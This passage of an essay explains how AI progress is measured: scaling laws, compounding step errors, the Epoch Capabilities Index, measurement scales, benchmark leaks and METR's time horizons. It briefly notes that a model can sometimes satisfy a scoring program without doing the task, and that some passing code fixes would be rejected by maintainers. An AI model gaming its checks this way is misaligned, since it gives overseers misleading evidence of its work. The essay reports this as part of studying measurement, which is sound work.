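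Du and colleagues also found that models with equal loss had nearly equal scores, whatever their size. This is the best argument for using loss to predict ability. But the finding held for base models that shared their training data, token vocabulary and general design, so they differed in very little except size and training length.

### Predicting scores before training

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's pass rate on short programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate. The forecast worked well for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

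The logarithm matters because a normal test can't distinguish a model with a 0.03 percent chance of a correct ten-token answer, as in the table above, from one with no chance. If a developer samples 10,000 answers from the first model, about three will be right, so the developer can detect the rise from 0.03 to 1.8 percent long before the ordinary score moves. This works only if small models succeed occasionally, which is presumably why OpenAI excluded the hardest problems. The report also describes a test on which larger models had been getting worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

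*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used two curves to predict its Llama 3 models' scores on a benchmark of school science questions. The first related training compute to the loss on the correct answers. The second, an S-curve fitted to small models and the earlier Llama 2 family, related that loss to the share of questions answered correctly. Together, the curves covered four orders of magnitude of compute and only slightly underestimated the largest model's score.

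These were individual successes that companies chose to publish. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed other researchers' results for 46 tasks and found that performance followed a simple trend as loss fell on only 39 percent of them. On the rest, performance got worse, changed direction, jumped, or showed no clear pattern. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment, such as measuring the loss on a different text, could change the trend completely.

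The figure of 39 percent probably exaggerates the problem for the largest companies. The models in that data had at most about seven billion parameters, and on many tasks models of that size are still on the flat part of the curve. But a company that forecasts a new generation from test runs faces the same difficulty, because those runs are also small. Average performance across many tasks is easier to predict, because jumps on different tasks happen at different points and partly cancel out. In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (2024), Gadre and colleagues, who had collected the data, predicted the average error on 17 tasks from runs with a twentieth of the compute. A forecaster can therefore say more about a broad index than about any one job a customer has in mind.

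### How errors compound

Long tasks make the link between prediction and success steeper still. Suppose a task consists of n steps, that the model gets each step right with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of finishing is p^n. Setting this to one half and solving for n gives the number of steps the model completes at even odds:

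n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time can complete a task of about 69 steps half the time. At 99.9 percent, the task can be about 693 steps long, though the second model scores less than one percentage point higher on a test of single steps. When errors are rare, the number of steps is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the model complete tasks ten times as long. A small gain in accuracy can therefore justify a claim of "ten times better" if the claim refers to task length.

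The multiple is the same at any level of reliability, but the task lengths shrink quickly when users need better than even odds of success. A model with 99.9 percent accuracy per step can complete only about 10 steps if the whole task has to succeed 99 percent of the time.

Yann LeCun has used the formula to argue that language models are doomed, because even a small chance of error at each token makes the chance of a correct answer fall exponentially with length. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a model would write 10,000 tokens without an error about once in 22,000 attempts. Models now write proofs of that length that a computer can check, so either their error rate per token is far below one in a thousand or most of their errors don't ruin the result, and probably both.

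More compute alone would only slowly increase the length of tasks a model can complete. The loss on a step is the negative logarithm of p, so the number of steps is 0.69 divided by that loss. If the loss on the steps fell at the same rate as the reducible loss in the 2022 scaling law, ten times the compute would allow tasks about 1.4 times as long. Tasks ten times as long would require about three million times the compute. METR measured tenfold growth in task length within a year, so either the loss on the steps must fall much faster than the average loss, or something other than better prediction must account for most of the growth.

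### A test of plain execution

Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of many steps directly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They wanted a task that required no knowledge or planning, so that a model could fail only by carrying out the steps badly. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers. Each turn, they named one or more words, and the model had to look up the numbers, add them to a running total and report the new total.

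The main experiments used two families of openly available models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. All but the smallest models got the first turn right essentially every time, so a one-turn test would have shown almost no advantage from using a larger one. Over many turns, the larger models kept the total correct for much longer. Even so, the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50 percent chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. A constant accuracy of about 95 percent per turn would produce that result, but that doesn't fit a model that almost never failed on the first turn.

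Accuracy fell as the task went on, possibly because models handle long texts less well. To separate this from other causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the earlier turns, planting wrong totals in some versions and correcting every total in others. They measured accuracy at turn 100, counting an answer as right if the model correctly updated the total it was given. When every earlier total was correct, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length did matter. But the more wrong totals the record held, the more new mistakes the models made. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. It makes sense for a program trained to continue text, since text full of wrong sums is more likely to continue with another one.

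The effect persisted even in models with hundreds of billions of parameters, although they handled the length of the text almost perfectly. It disappeared in models trained with reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before each answer. Those models also completed far more steps within one turn. Without intermediate text, even very large models could chain only a handful of additions, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 1,000.

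The experiment supports the formula's main lesson, that small differences in accuracy per step grow into large differences in the length of task a model can complete. It also shows that assuming a constant p is too optimistic for ordinary models, because their accuracy falls as the task goes on. In real work the assumption can also be too pessimistic, because some mistakes can be repaired. A programmer who makes a mistake usually finds it when the program crashes, and a model that runs its own code can do the same, but the dictionary task gives no such warning. If a model with 99 percent accuracy catches and repairs nine mistakes in ten, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and the model gets through 693 steps instead of 69.

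Tasks also differ in difficulty, so errors at different steps aren't independent even if the model repairs none of them. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of its tasks and errs on 2 percent of steps in the others. Its average accuracy is 99 percent per step, and the formula predicts that its success rate will fall to one half at 69 steps. But its overall success rate never falls below one half, however long the tasks are, because it always finishes the easy ones. Average accuracy per step therefore isn't enough to work out how long a task the model can do.

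### Equal loss, unequal ability

The experiments on loss and scores mostly used base models, and the products that people use have gone through reinforcement learning as well. In his essay of 4 December 2026, Kaplan set the losses of commercial models beside their scores. The scores come from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心 lists the figures:

| Model | Loss | AECI |
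|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The losses are comparable only within each company, and index scores are comparable only within the same version of the index. Epoch AI's public version scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, close to Anthropic's figures but not identical. A reference page titled *Epoch AI* explains that Anthropic added hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks to the public data, with few links between the two sets, and warns against comparing AECI scores directly with the public ones.

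Models can get better at tasks without getting better at predicting text. Between June 2024 and February 2025, the score rose by 10.5 points across the three Sonnet models, or about 16 points a year, while their loss stayed the same. OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Kaplan attributes gains of this kind to large-scale reinforcement learning.

GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's best predictor of text at the time, yet it scored 12 points below o3, whose loss was clearly higher. OpenAI had trained o1 and o3, but not GPT-4.5, to reason at length before answering. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) says that a limit based on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

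Loss still matters. GPT-4o is the fairer comparison for GPT-4.5 because it also lacked the training in long reasoning. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. Better prediction did bring better results when the later training was roughly similar, and o3 looks out of place because its later training was different. Faisal quotes Kaplan's own summary, that loss tends to set a floor for a model's abilities but no ceiling.

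Anthropic's newer models fit the same description. According to 机器之心, seven of them from June to November 2026, three of which Anthropic hasn't released, have losses between 0.250 and 0.225 and AECI scores between 169.9 and 186.3. A straight line through the seven points gives about 5.6 AECI points for every 0.01 drop in loss, and the correlation between loss and score is −0.95. Over a few months at one company, loss was a good guide to ability. But the later models also benefited from newer reinforcement learning, so some of the gains along the line didn't come from lower loss. A lower loss also didn't always come with a higher score. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 177.4 with a loss of 0.243, while an internal model from August scored 175.8 with a loss of 0.238. The line fails completely for the Sonnet models, for which it would predict no improvement.

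A developer can also change the loss without changing what the finished model can do. Developers normally reduce the learning rate, the size of the adjustments to the parameters, towards the end of pretraining. According to Kaplan, a different schedule can leave the loss higher but make no difference after reinforcement learning. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be arbitrarily capable.

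### How fast models improve at a fixed loss

Kaplan picked his examples to show a gap between loss and ability, so they can't show how large the gap usually is. Ivanov estimated its size from the 19 open-weight reasoning models whose losses he had calculated. These models, whose parameters anyone can download, came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and have between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. He fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on the public index from its release date and its base model's loss, adjusted for differences in tokens. The formula explains 90 percent of the variation in scores.

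The coefficient for the date measures how much scores rise each year among models with the same loss. It is 6.9 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era. The coefficient is 52 percent of that rate, with an interval of 35 to 75 percent. On this estimate, roughly half of the progress would have happened with no improvement in text prediction.

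The release date is only a proxy for everything that changed over those eighteen months, including better reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought. It may also include imitation of stronger closed models, a source of progress that the leading companies don't have. The period began soon after reasoning models first appeared, when easy gains may have been unusually plentiful. Ivanov doesn't know whether the result carries over to closed models, particularly if a limit on loss led companies to put all their effort into later training. In that case, the figure for progress at a fixed loss could well be higher than 52 percent.

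Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. This rough comparison suggests that a little over half of the recent pace depends on reasoning, which is similar to Ivanov's result. The two groups also differ in other ways, so the agreement may be partly luck.

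### Why the loss broke its trend and the scores did not

If loss accounts for about half of the progress in scores, the much faster fall in OpenAI's loss since early 2026 should have made scores rise faster too. METR estimates the acceleration in loss at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, but Epoch's index and METR's own Capability Index show no matching acceleration.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures, which METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed on 5 December 2026. They suggest that a model's score depends on its loss and on how well it uses additional output tokens. A model that gets more out of a long chain of thought can therefore score higher with the same loss. Both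 indices let models write as much as they need, so they reflect improvements in loss and in the use of tokens.

On this account, OpenAI made most of its progress before 2026 by getting models to use long answers well, while the loss hardly changed. It then made rapid progress in pretraining. Scores could have risen at a steady rate throughout if gains from longer answers slowed down as gains from pretraining sped up. These two changes could plausibly have coincided because a company has a limited number of researchers and chips. When it moves them from one kind of training to the other, progress should slow in the first and speed up in the second.

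The researchers offer this idea as a hypothesis, in a series of notes that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. It fits a finding by OpenAI, reported by 机器之心, that its models can do more tasks without any chain of thought as loss falls. We would expect this if loss mainly tracks what a model can do straight away, and the indices track what it can do with time to write. Scoring the whole series of OpenAI models with intermediate text switched off would test the hypothesis directly. If METR's researchers are right, those scores should show a break in early 2026, much as the loss does.

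A more mundane possibility is that the measured break in the loss is exaggerated, for the same reasons that apply to OpenAI's small set of code. The indices may also be too coarse to show a change within a few months, especially if their benchmarks contain too few problems that the newest models still fail.

### What a loss forecast is worth

A company that expects its next base model to have a lower loss has good reason to expect higher average scores, provided that its later training is at least as good. It can make fairly specific predictions about tasks that its current models complete some of the time, because success changes quickly in that range and the company can measure the slope. It cannot use the loss to predict when a model will first complete a task that every current model fails in thousands of attempts. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that Pachocki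 expects a burst of advances in the algorithms for training AI as early as 2027. The loss curve can support the expectation that OpenAI will have a better predictor by then, but Pachocki's expectation that a better predictor will be able to invent such algorithms is a judgement based on what happened at earlier losses.

The forecast also does not determine the factor in "several times smarter". Suppose the loss per token on an answer halves from 0.1 to 0.05. By the formula for exact answers, the model becomes 1.05 times as likely to get a one-token answer right, 1.6 times as likely for a ten-token answer and 12 times as likely for a fifty-token answer. All three multiples describe the same improvement, so a speaker can choose the multiple by choosing the test.

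## What a benchmark score measures, and whether it can be multiplied

An index built from dozens of benchmarks leaves less room for choosing a flattering test. On AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149. These scores can't be meaningfully divided the way lengths or weights can, so their ratio of 1.17 doesn't mean that o3 is 17 percent smarter.

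### Order, distance and ratio

The usual classification of scales comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946). Its ordinal, interval and ratio scales are relevant here.

An ordinal scale gives only an order. The runner who comes second in a marathon beats the one who comes fourth, but you can't tell from their places whether the gap was a second or an hour. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers also represent equal differences in what is measured. For example, warming water from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius raises its temperature by as much as warming it from 20 to 30. But water at 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as water at 10. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68 and 50, and their ratio is 1.36 instead of 2.

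A ratio scale also has a true zero, a point where none of the quantity is left. A four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre plank, and would still be twice as long if both were measured in inches. The kelvin scale is a ratio scale for temperature because it starts at absolute zero. In kelvins, the water at 20 degrees Celsius is less than 4 percent hotter than the water at 10.

"Twice as smart" is a ratio, so it needs a scale on which zero means no intelligence. One can check such a claim by replacing the scale with another that its makers could just as well have chosen. If the factor changes, it came from the choice of scale.

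### IQ as the familiar case

Psychologists have tested human intelligence for more than a century without finding a scale of this kind. The makers of an IQ test give it to a large sample of people and convert each result into a position relative to others of the same age. They set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results spread, at 15. A person who scores 130 has done better than about 98 percent of people of the same age. If the makers had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same person would score 700, which is 1.4 times the average instead of 1.3 times.

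Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, criticised studies that reported gains in intelligence after a short course of mental exercises. He argued that the researchers had treated IQ points like inches or grams, which have a true zero. *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, a paper on diagnosing learning disabilities, makes the stronger argument that IQ is an ordinal scale at best. For IQ to be an interval scale, equal steps in score would have to represent equal differences in the underlying ability, so the step from 85 to 100 would have to represent as much ability as the step from 130 to 145.

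In 2017, Masayoshi Son predicted that a future computer would have an IQ of many thousands. IQ describes a person's position among other people. If scores followed the normal curve all the way up, the highest scorer among eight billion people would get about 195, so a score of many thousands doesn't correspond to any position.

### How the Epoch index works

Epoch AI borrowed the method behind its Capabilities Index, or ECI, from educational testing, where students often sit different exams and examiners still want to compare them. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

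score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

The function relating a model's capability to its benchmark score is an S-shaped curve called the logistic curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point. With a steep slope, a few points of capability separate a low score from a high one.

Software then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Models tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark link the two, so the fit can also compare models that never took the same test. The fit does not use release dates or compute. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent, because completely failing or passing a benchmark shows little about how weak or strong a model is.

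*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the approach, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four in five of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had no score, so the approach relied on the curve to estimate the missing scores.

### Where the zero and the unit come from

The formula uses capability and difficulty only through the difference between them. If Epoch AI added 1,000 to every C and every D, all the expected scores would stay the same. They would also stay the same if it halved every C and D and doubled every slope. Someone therefore has to choose where zero lies and how big a point is, because benchmark results can't determine either.

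The ratio between two models' scores depends on where the scale puts zero. Ho and colleagues put zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, and set that benchmark's slope to one. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which is 1.46 times as much. Epoch AI's index now fixes the same two models at 130 and 150, which makes the ratio 1.15. The index gives GPT-4o 127 and o3 149, a ratio of 1.17. Subtracting 100 from both scores raises that ratio to 1.8, and subtracting 126 raises it to 23. Epoch AI's page for the index describes absolute values as "meaningless by themselves".

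Shifting or stretching the scale doesn't change how large one gap between scores is relative to another. Ho and colleagues suggest using the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as a yardstick, and find that OpenAI's o1-mini is about half such a step above GPT-4. If a company leader said that the next step will be one and a half times as large as the last, that claim wouldn't depend on where Epoch AI put its zero.

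### What a fixed gap multiplies

A gap on the index also has a definite meaning in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50 percent chance means odds of 1, and an 80 percent chance means odds of 4. Rearranging the formula gives

odds = e^(α × (C − D))

so a model that gains g points multiplies its odds by e^(α × g), however hard the benchmark is and wherever the model started. Epoch AI's page compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A gain of 10 points multiplies the odds by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI.

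For the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the formula gives these expected results:

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Score at ECI 130 | 23% | 4% |
| Score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Ratio of the scores | 2.6 | 19 |
| Ratio of the odds | 5 | 67 |

Only the ratio of the odds would be the same for any other pair of models 20 points apart. If both models scored close to 100 percent, for example, the ratio of their scores would be close to one. "Sixty-seven times the odds of success on ARC-AGI" is a legitimate multiple, but it has to name the benchmark, because the same gap gives a factor of five on WeirdML.

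### Altman's logarithm

In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Altman writes that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of its training compute, its data and the compute it uses to produce answers. This scale has no true zero either, because its values depend on the unit used to count compute. Taken literally, the rule moves intelligence from 25 to 26, an increase of 4 percent, when compute rises from 10^25 to 10^26 operations. With compute counted in units of 10^24 operations, the same rise moves intelligence from 1 to 2 and doubles it. On Altman's account, ten times the resources adds one step to intelligence rather than multiplying it.

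Whether each tenfold increase in compute brings an equal gain depends on the measure. Under the 2022 scaling law, each increase removes about 30 percent of the remaining reducible loss, so the loss falls by less each time. Starting from Chinchilla, the first two increases would lower it by about 0.07 and then 0.05. ECI comes closer to equal steps. Ho and colleagues point out that benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve as compute grows by factors of ten, and the index converts scores back through an S-curve. ECI should therefore be close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. That agrees with Altman's rule, though partly because of how Epoch AI built the index.

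If intelligence grows this way, each step costs ten times as much as the one before. A company would keep paying only if each step were also worth far more than the last. Altman therefore needs his separate claim about economic value, from which he concludes that exponentially growing investment has no reason to stop soon. On this reading, a large multiple could only refer to economic value.

### The missing y-axis

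Some critics think even the interval claims go too far. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, by Lizka Vaintrob, argues that people read slopes and jumps from charts whose vertical axis has no natural unit. Most benchmarks are mixed collections of tasks, scored by the fraction completed. Designers choose the tasks, and if many tasks are about equally hard, a small improvement around that level of difficulty looks like a large one.

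Vaintrob's main example is FrontierMath, a collection of 300 difficult mathematics problems. A jump of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved problems. The same gain could come from a better training method that made the model stronger at mathematics in general, or from one skill that 60 similar problems had in common. Even the ranking of two models can be unclear. One model might solve 40 percent of the ordinary problems and 20 percent of the hardest set, while another solves 60 percent and 5 percent. Two of Google's Gemini 3 models seemed to differ in about this way, and calling either better at mathematics requires deciding which problems count for more.

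Combining benchmarks removes some of these distortions, but probably not all. If designers all favour tasks that separate today's leading models, their tests will share the same bias. Vaintrob suggests that 20 benchmarks with the same trend may be worth only about three independent pieces of evidence.

ECI's equal steps also depend on the assumption that a logistic curve correctly relates capability to benchmark scores. Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. On the logistic curve, scores of 50, 88 and 98.2 percent on a benchmark are equally far apart in capability. If Epoch AI had used the S-curve of the normal distribution, which looks almost identical on a chart, the second gap would be about 22 percent smaller than the first. Other measures differ from ECI by much more. When Epoch AI launched the index,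 a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so progress that was linear in ECI was exponential in time horizon.

A more basic objection, which would apply even if everyone agreed on the curve, is that benchmark questions only stand in for the work people want from models, such as research, programming or medical advice. The relationship between the odds of a right answer and the quality of that work could have almost any shape. Chess ratings work almost exactly like ECI, and an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Few people mind reading these ratings as chess skill, because the purpose of chess skill is to win games.

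Defenders of the index don't need to settle this. If a higher score goes with greater ability, the models stay in the same order however the scale is stretched, and a lead across many benchmarks is good evidence that one model is better than another. The index can also be used to forecast scores on individual benchmarks. By the formula, a model at 160 should get about 96 percent on ARC-AGI and 76 percent on WeirdML. Anyone can check these forecasts without a theory of intelligence.

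Such predictions have been fairly accurate. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81 percent of the variation on average, although Ho and colleagues had fitted it to those same scores. In a harder test, they used the index to predict METR's time horizons for models they had held back. It explained 85 percent of the variation, against 62 percent for the median single benchmark. But a single number does not show how models specialise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a programming benchmark, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that uses images, while Google's models tended to show the opposite pattern.

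The critics are right that no current index can support the claim "three times smarter", and Epoch AI doesn't dispute this. The numbers are still useful for planning, because a company that wants to know which tests the next model will pass needs only the forecasts.

### Measures with a true zero

Money and errors both have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one amount is several times another. A survey of metrics by METR (2026) includes the cost of reaching a fixed score. Suppose a programmer charges $400 for a repair, the current model does it for $20 and the next one does it for $5. The current model then costs four times as much as the next one, and the programmer costs 80 times as much. These ratios are the same in any currency. Altman also makes this type of claim in his essay when he writes that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year.

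This measure fails when the older model can't do the repair at any price, because the factor then has no finite value. This is common. METR cites research which found that newer generations gained mainly by completing more tasks and completing them more reliably, and less by being cheaper on tasks that older models could already do.

Error rates are useful for reliable models, because going from 95 to 97.5 percent adds little to the score but halves the number of failures. Engineers often count "nines", the number of times the error rate has fallen by a factor of ten. A success rate of 90 percent is one nine, 99 percent is two and 99.9 percent is three. The third nine may be the only one that matters to someone who wants to stop checking answers, though someone who has to check every answer anyway may hardly notice it.

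### Ceilings, leaks and training for the test

A count of errors is only as accurate as the answer key. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from history to genetics, was for years the standard test of language models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, and that later models reached 86.4 percent (GPT-4) and 90.2 percent (GPT-4.1). About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't seen the answer key can't score much above 93 percent.

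GPT-4.1 made 28 percent fewer errors than GPT-4 when measured against a perfect score, but 54 percent fewer when measured against a ceiling of 93.5 percent, because many of the remaining errors come from mistakes in the exam itself. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores, and researchers have written harder exams. Models score low on each new exam at first, and those scores can't be compared directly with the old ones.

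Leaked questions are harder to correct for. If a task and its solution are on the web, a model may have seen both in training and may answer correctly only because it remembers them. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* examines HCAST, a set of software tasks that makes up much of METR's time-horizon suite. Almost two thirds of the HCAST tasks that METR used carry some risk of contamination, and about a third have solutions that models could have found in their training data. This doesn't prove that any model memorised them. But leaks would raise scores on some tasks and not others, so no single correction to the total would remove their effect. Comparing success rates on leaked and unleaked tasks of similar difficulty would help show how large that effect is.

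Developers can also train for a test without seeing its questions, by having a model practise on thousands of similar problems until its score mainly reflects its skill at that type of problem. Epoch AI acknowledges that this can inflate the index, and mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models do it more aggressively. Developers may also publish only their better results. Epoch AI counters this by running some benchmarks itself and by using independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad scores. These checks help with selective reporting but not with training for a particular test, since a model trained that way will also do well when someone else runs the test.

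### From scores to work

Even a clean score on a realistic task may overstate how useful the model is to a customer. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real bugs in open-source software and counts a fix as correct if it passes the project's automatic tests. METR's *Notes* report a March 2026 check in which project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed. At that rate, a model that scores 80 percent would produce an acceptable fix about 40 percent of the time, at least without further human feedback.

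Discounting every score by the same proportion wouldn't change the multiple between models. If scores of 40 and 80 are halved to 20 and 40, the second is still twice the first. But the discount changes, and the multiple with it, if newer models write code that passes the tests but is no easier to maintain, or if they improve in ways the tests don't check. Lee argues that the gap is likely to widen, because longer tasks depend more on other people, on goals that change along the way and on results whose quality is open to dispute.

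Measurements of useful output give much smaller multiples than many benchmarks do. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent thought that AI tools had made their work 3 times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. When asked about value in the same words for each date, respondents estimated a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. By these estimates, the value of their work grew by about half in a year, while the length of task that models could complete grew roughly tenfold.

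People tend to judge their own speed badly. In an experiment with 47 newly recruited software developers, METR (2026) measured an effect of AI on speed of only about 4 percent, with a confidence interval that included zero. The true effect may have been much larger, because the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI were often missing from the experiment, so METR is changing the design.

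Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argued in July 2026 that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. Both figures can be right, because when code takes less effort to produce, researchers produce more of it, including code they wouldn't have bothered to write before.

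### Have discoveries sped up?

Counting discoveries doesn't rely on test questions or self-reports. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (14 August 2026) collects public records from computer security, mathematics and algorithm design. AI agents gathered the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

The clearest change is in security. The table compares the number of reported vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker might exploit) in four well-known sources of software. cURL transfers data over the internet, and OpenSSL encrypts it.

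| Software | All of 2025 | 2026 so far | Annual rate relative to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | about 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | about 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | about 2.8 times |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | about 2.5 times |

These are true ratios, but the flaws aren't equally important. Of the 15 cURL flaws credited to AI, 12 were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The security company VulnCheck found that reported flaws across all software rose 45 percent in the first half of 2026 over the previous six months, while flaws that attackers were known to have used rose 10 percent. Some of that difference may be due to delay, since attackers often start using a flaw months after its disclosure.

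METR found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but only modestly. The number of new combinatorics papers posted each month roughly doubled between January and July 2026, and AI helped resolve three problems from well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture, which was settled by a counterexample. METR's count ends in August 2026, so it leaves out everything AI has proved since.

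Seven records of progress in algorithms showed no clear acceleration. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, at a steady pace. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI had made five credited contributions, but these made up a fairly small share of the total progress. METR found this puzzling because researchers had reported that a simple AI system could beat the best known results on every optimisation problem they tried.

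The same generation of models coincided with an elevenfold increase in one record and no visible change in others. METR considers several explanations. People may have spent far more money on searching for vulnerabilities than on speeding up chess programs, or models may be better suited to some kinds of search. AI companies may also keep their best algorithmic discoveries secret. Google has published one such discovery. Its AlphaEvolve system made an important part of the software behind its Gemini models 23 percent faster, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1 percent.

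## Task length as a measure that doubles

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. It expresses test results in hours, which have a true zero, so "the next model will handle tasks three times as long" has a definite meaning. Journalists often turn this measure into a broader claim about ability. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that, according to METR, AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR had found a doubling in the length of the tasks, mostly software tasks, that models could complete.

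### From timed tasks to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They combined the software tasks in HCAST, the machine learning research problems in RE-Bench, and 66 new short tasks. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, usually gets about four attempts at each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable measurements for 29 percent of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

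Each model then gets six attempts at every task, using software that lets it run commands and see the results. METR's staff review suspicious successes, because a model can sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. How long a model takes doesn't affect its score, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR then fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape that Epoch AI uses for its index, to the successes and failures:

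P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's probability of success is one half. For any other success rate p, METR's (2026) note on modelling assumptions gives the matching task length as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

Suppose model A makes 40 attempts at tasks of each of five lengths. All the numbers in this table are invented:

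| Human time | A's successes out of 40 | Fitted curve for A | Curve for B, with twice the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 35 | 87% | 92% |
| 15 minutes | 29 | 73% | 81% |
| 1 hour | 20 | 50% | 62% |
| 4 hours | 11 | 27% | 38% |
| 16 hours | 5 | 13% | 19% |

The curve that fits model A has a β of about 0.7. It crosses 50 percent at about one hour, which is A's horizon, and 80 percent at about 8 minutes. Model B has the same β and a horizon of two hours. Its odds of success are 1.6 times A's at every task length, but its success rate is never more than about 12 percentage points higher.

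### The measured trend

In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, re-estimated 14 models after METR had enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. The table compares the two suites, with 95 percent confidence intervals where METR gives them:

| Period | Suite | Doubling time in days | Growth per year |
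|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Original | 196 (162–223) | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 (129–211) | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Enlarged | 131 (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 | 10 times |
| Since 2024 | Enlarged | 89 | 17 times |

Growth has sped up on both task suites, but how much depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On the new suite, METR's task-length estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. These changes made the trend steeper, even though the two suites share most of their tasks.

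The estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend:

| Model | Released | Horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
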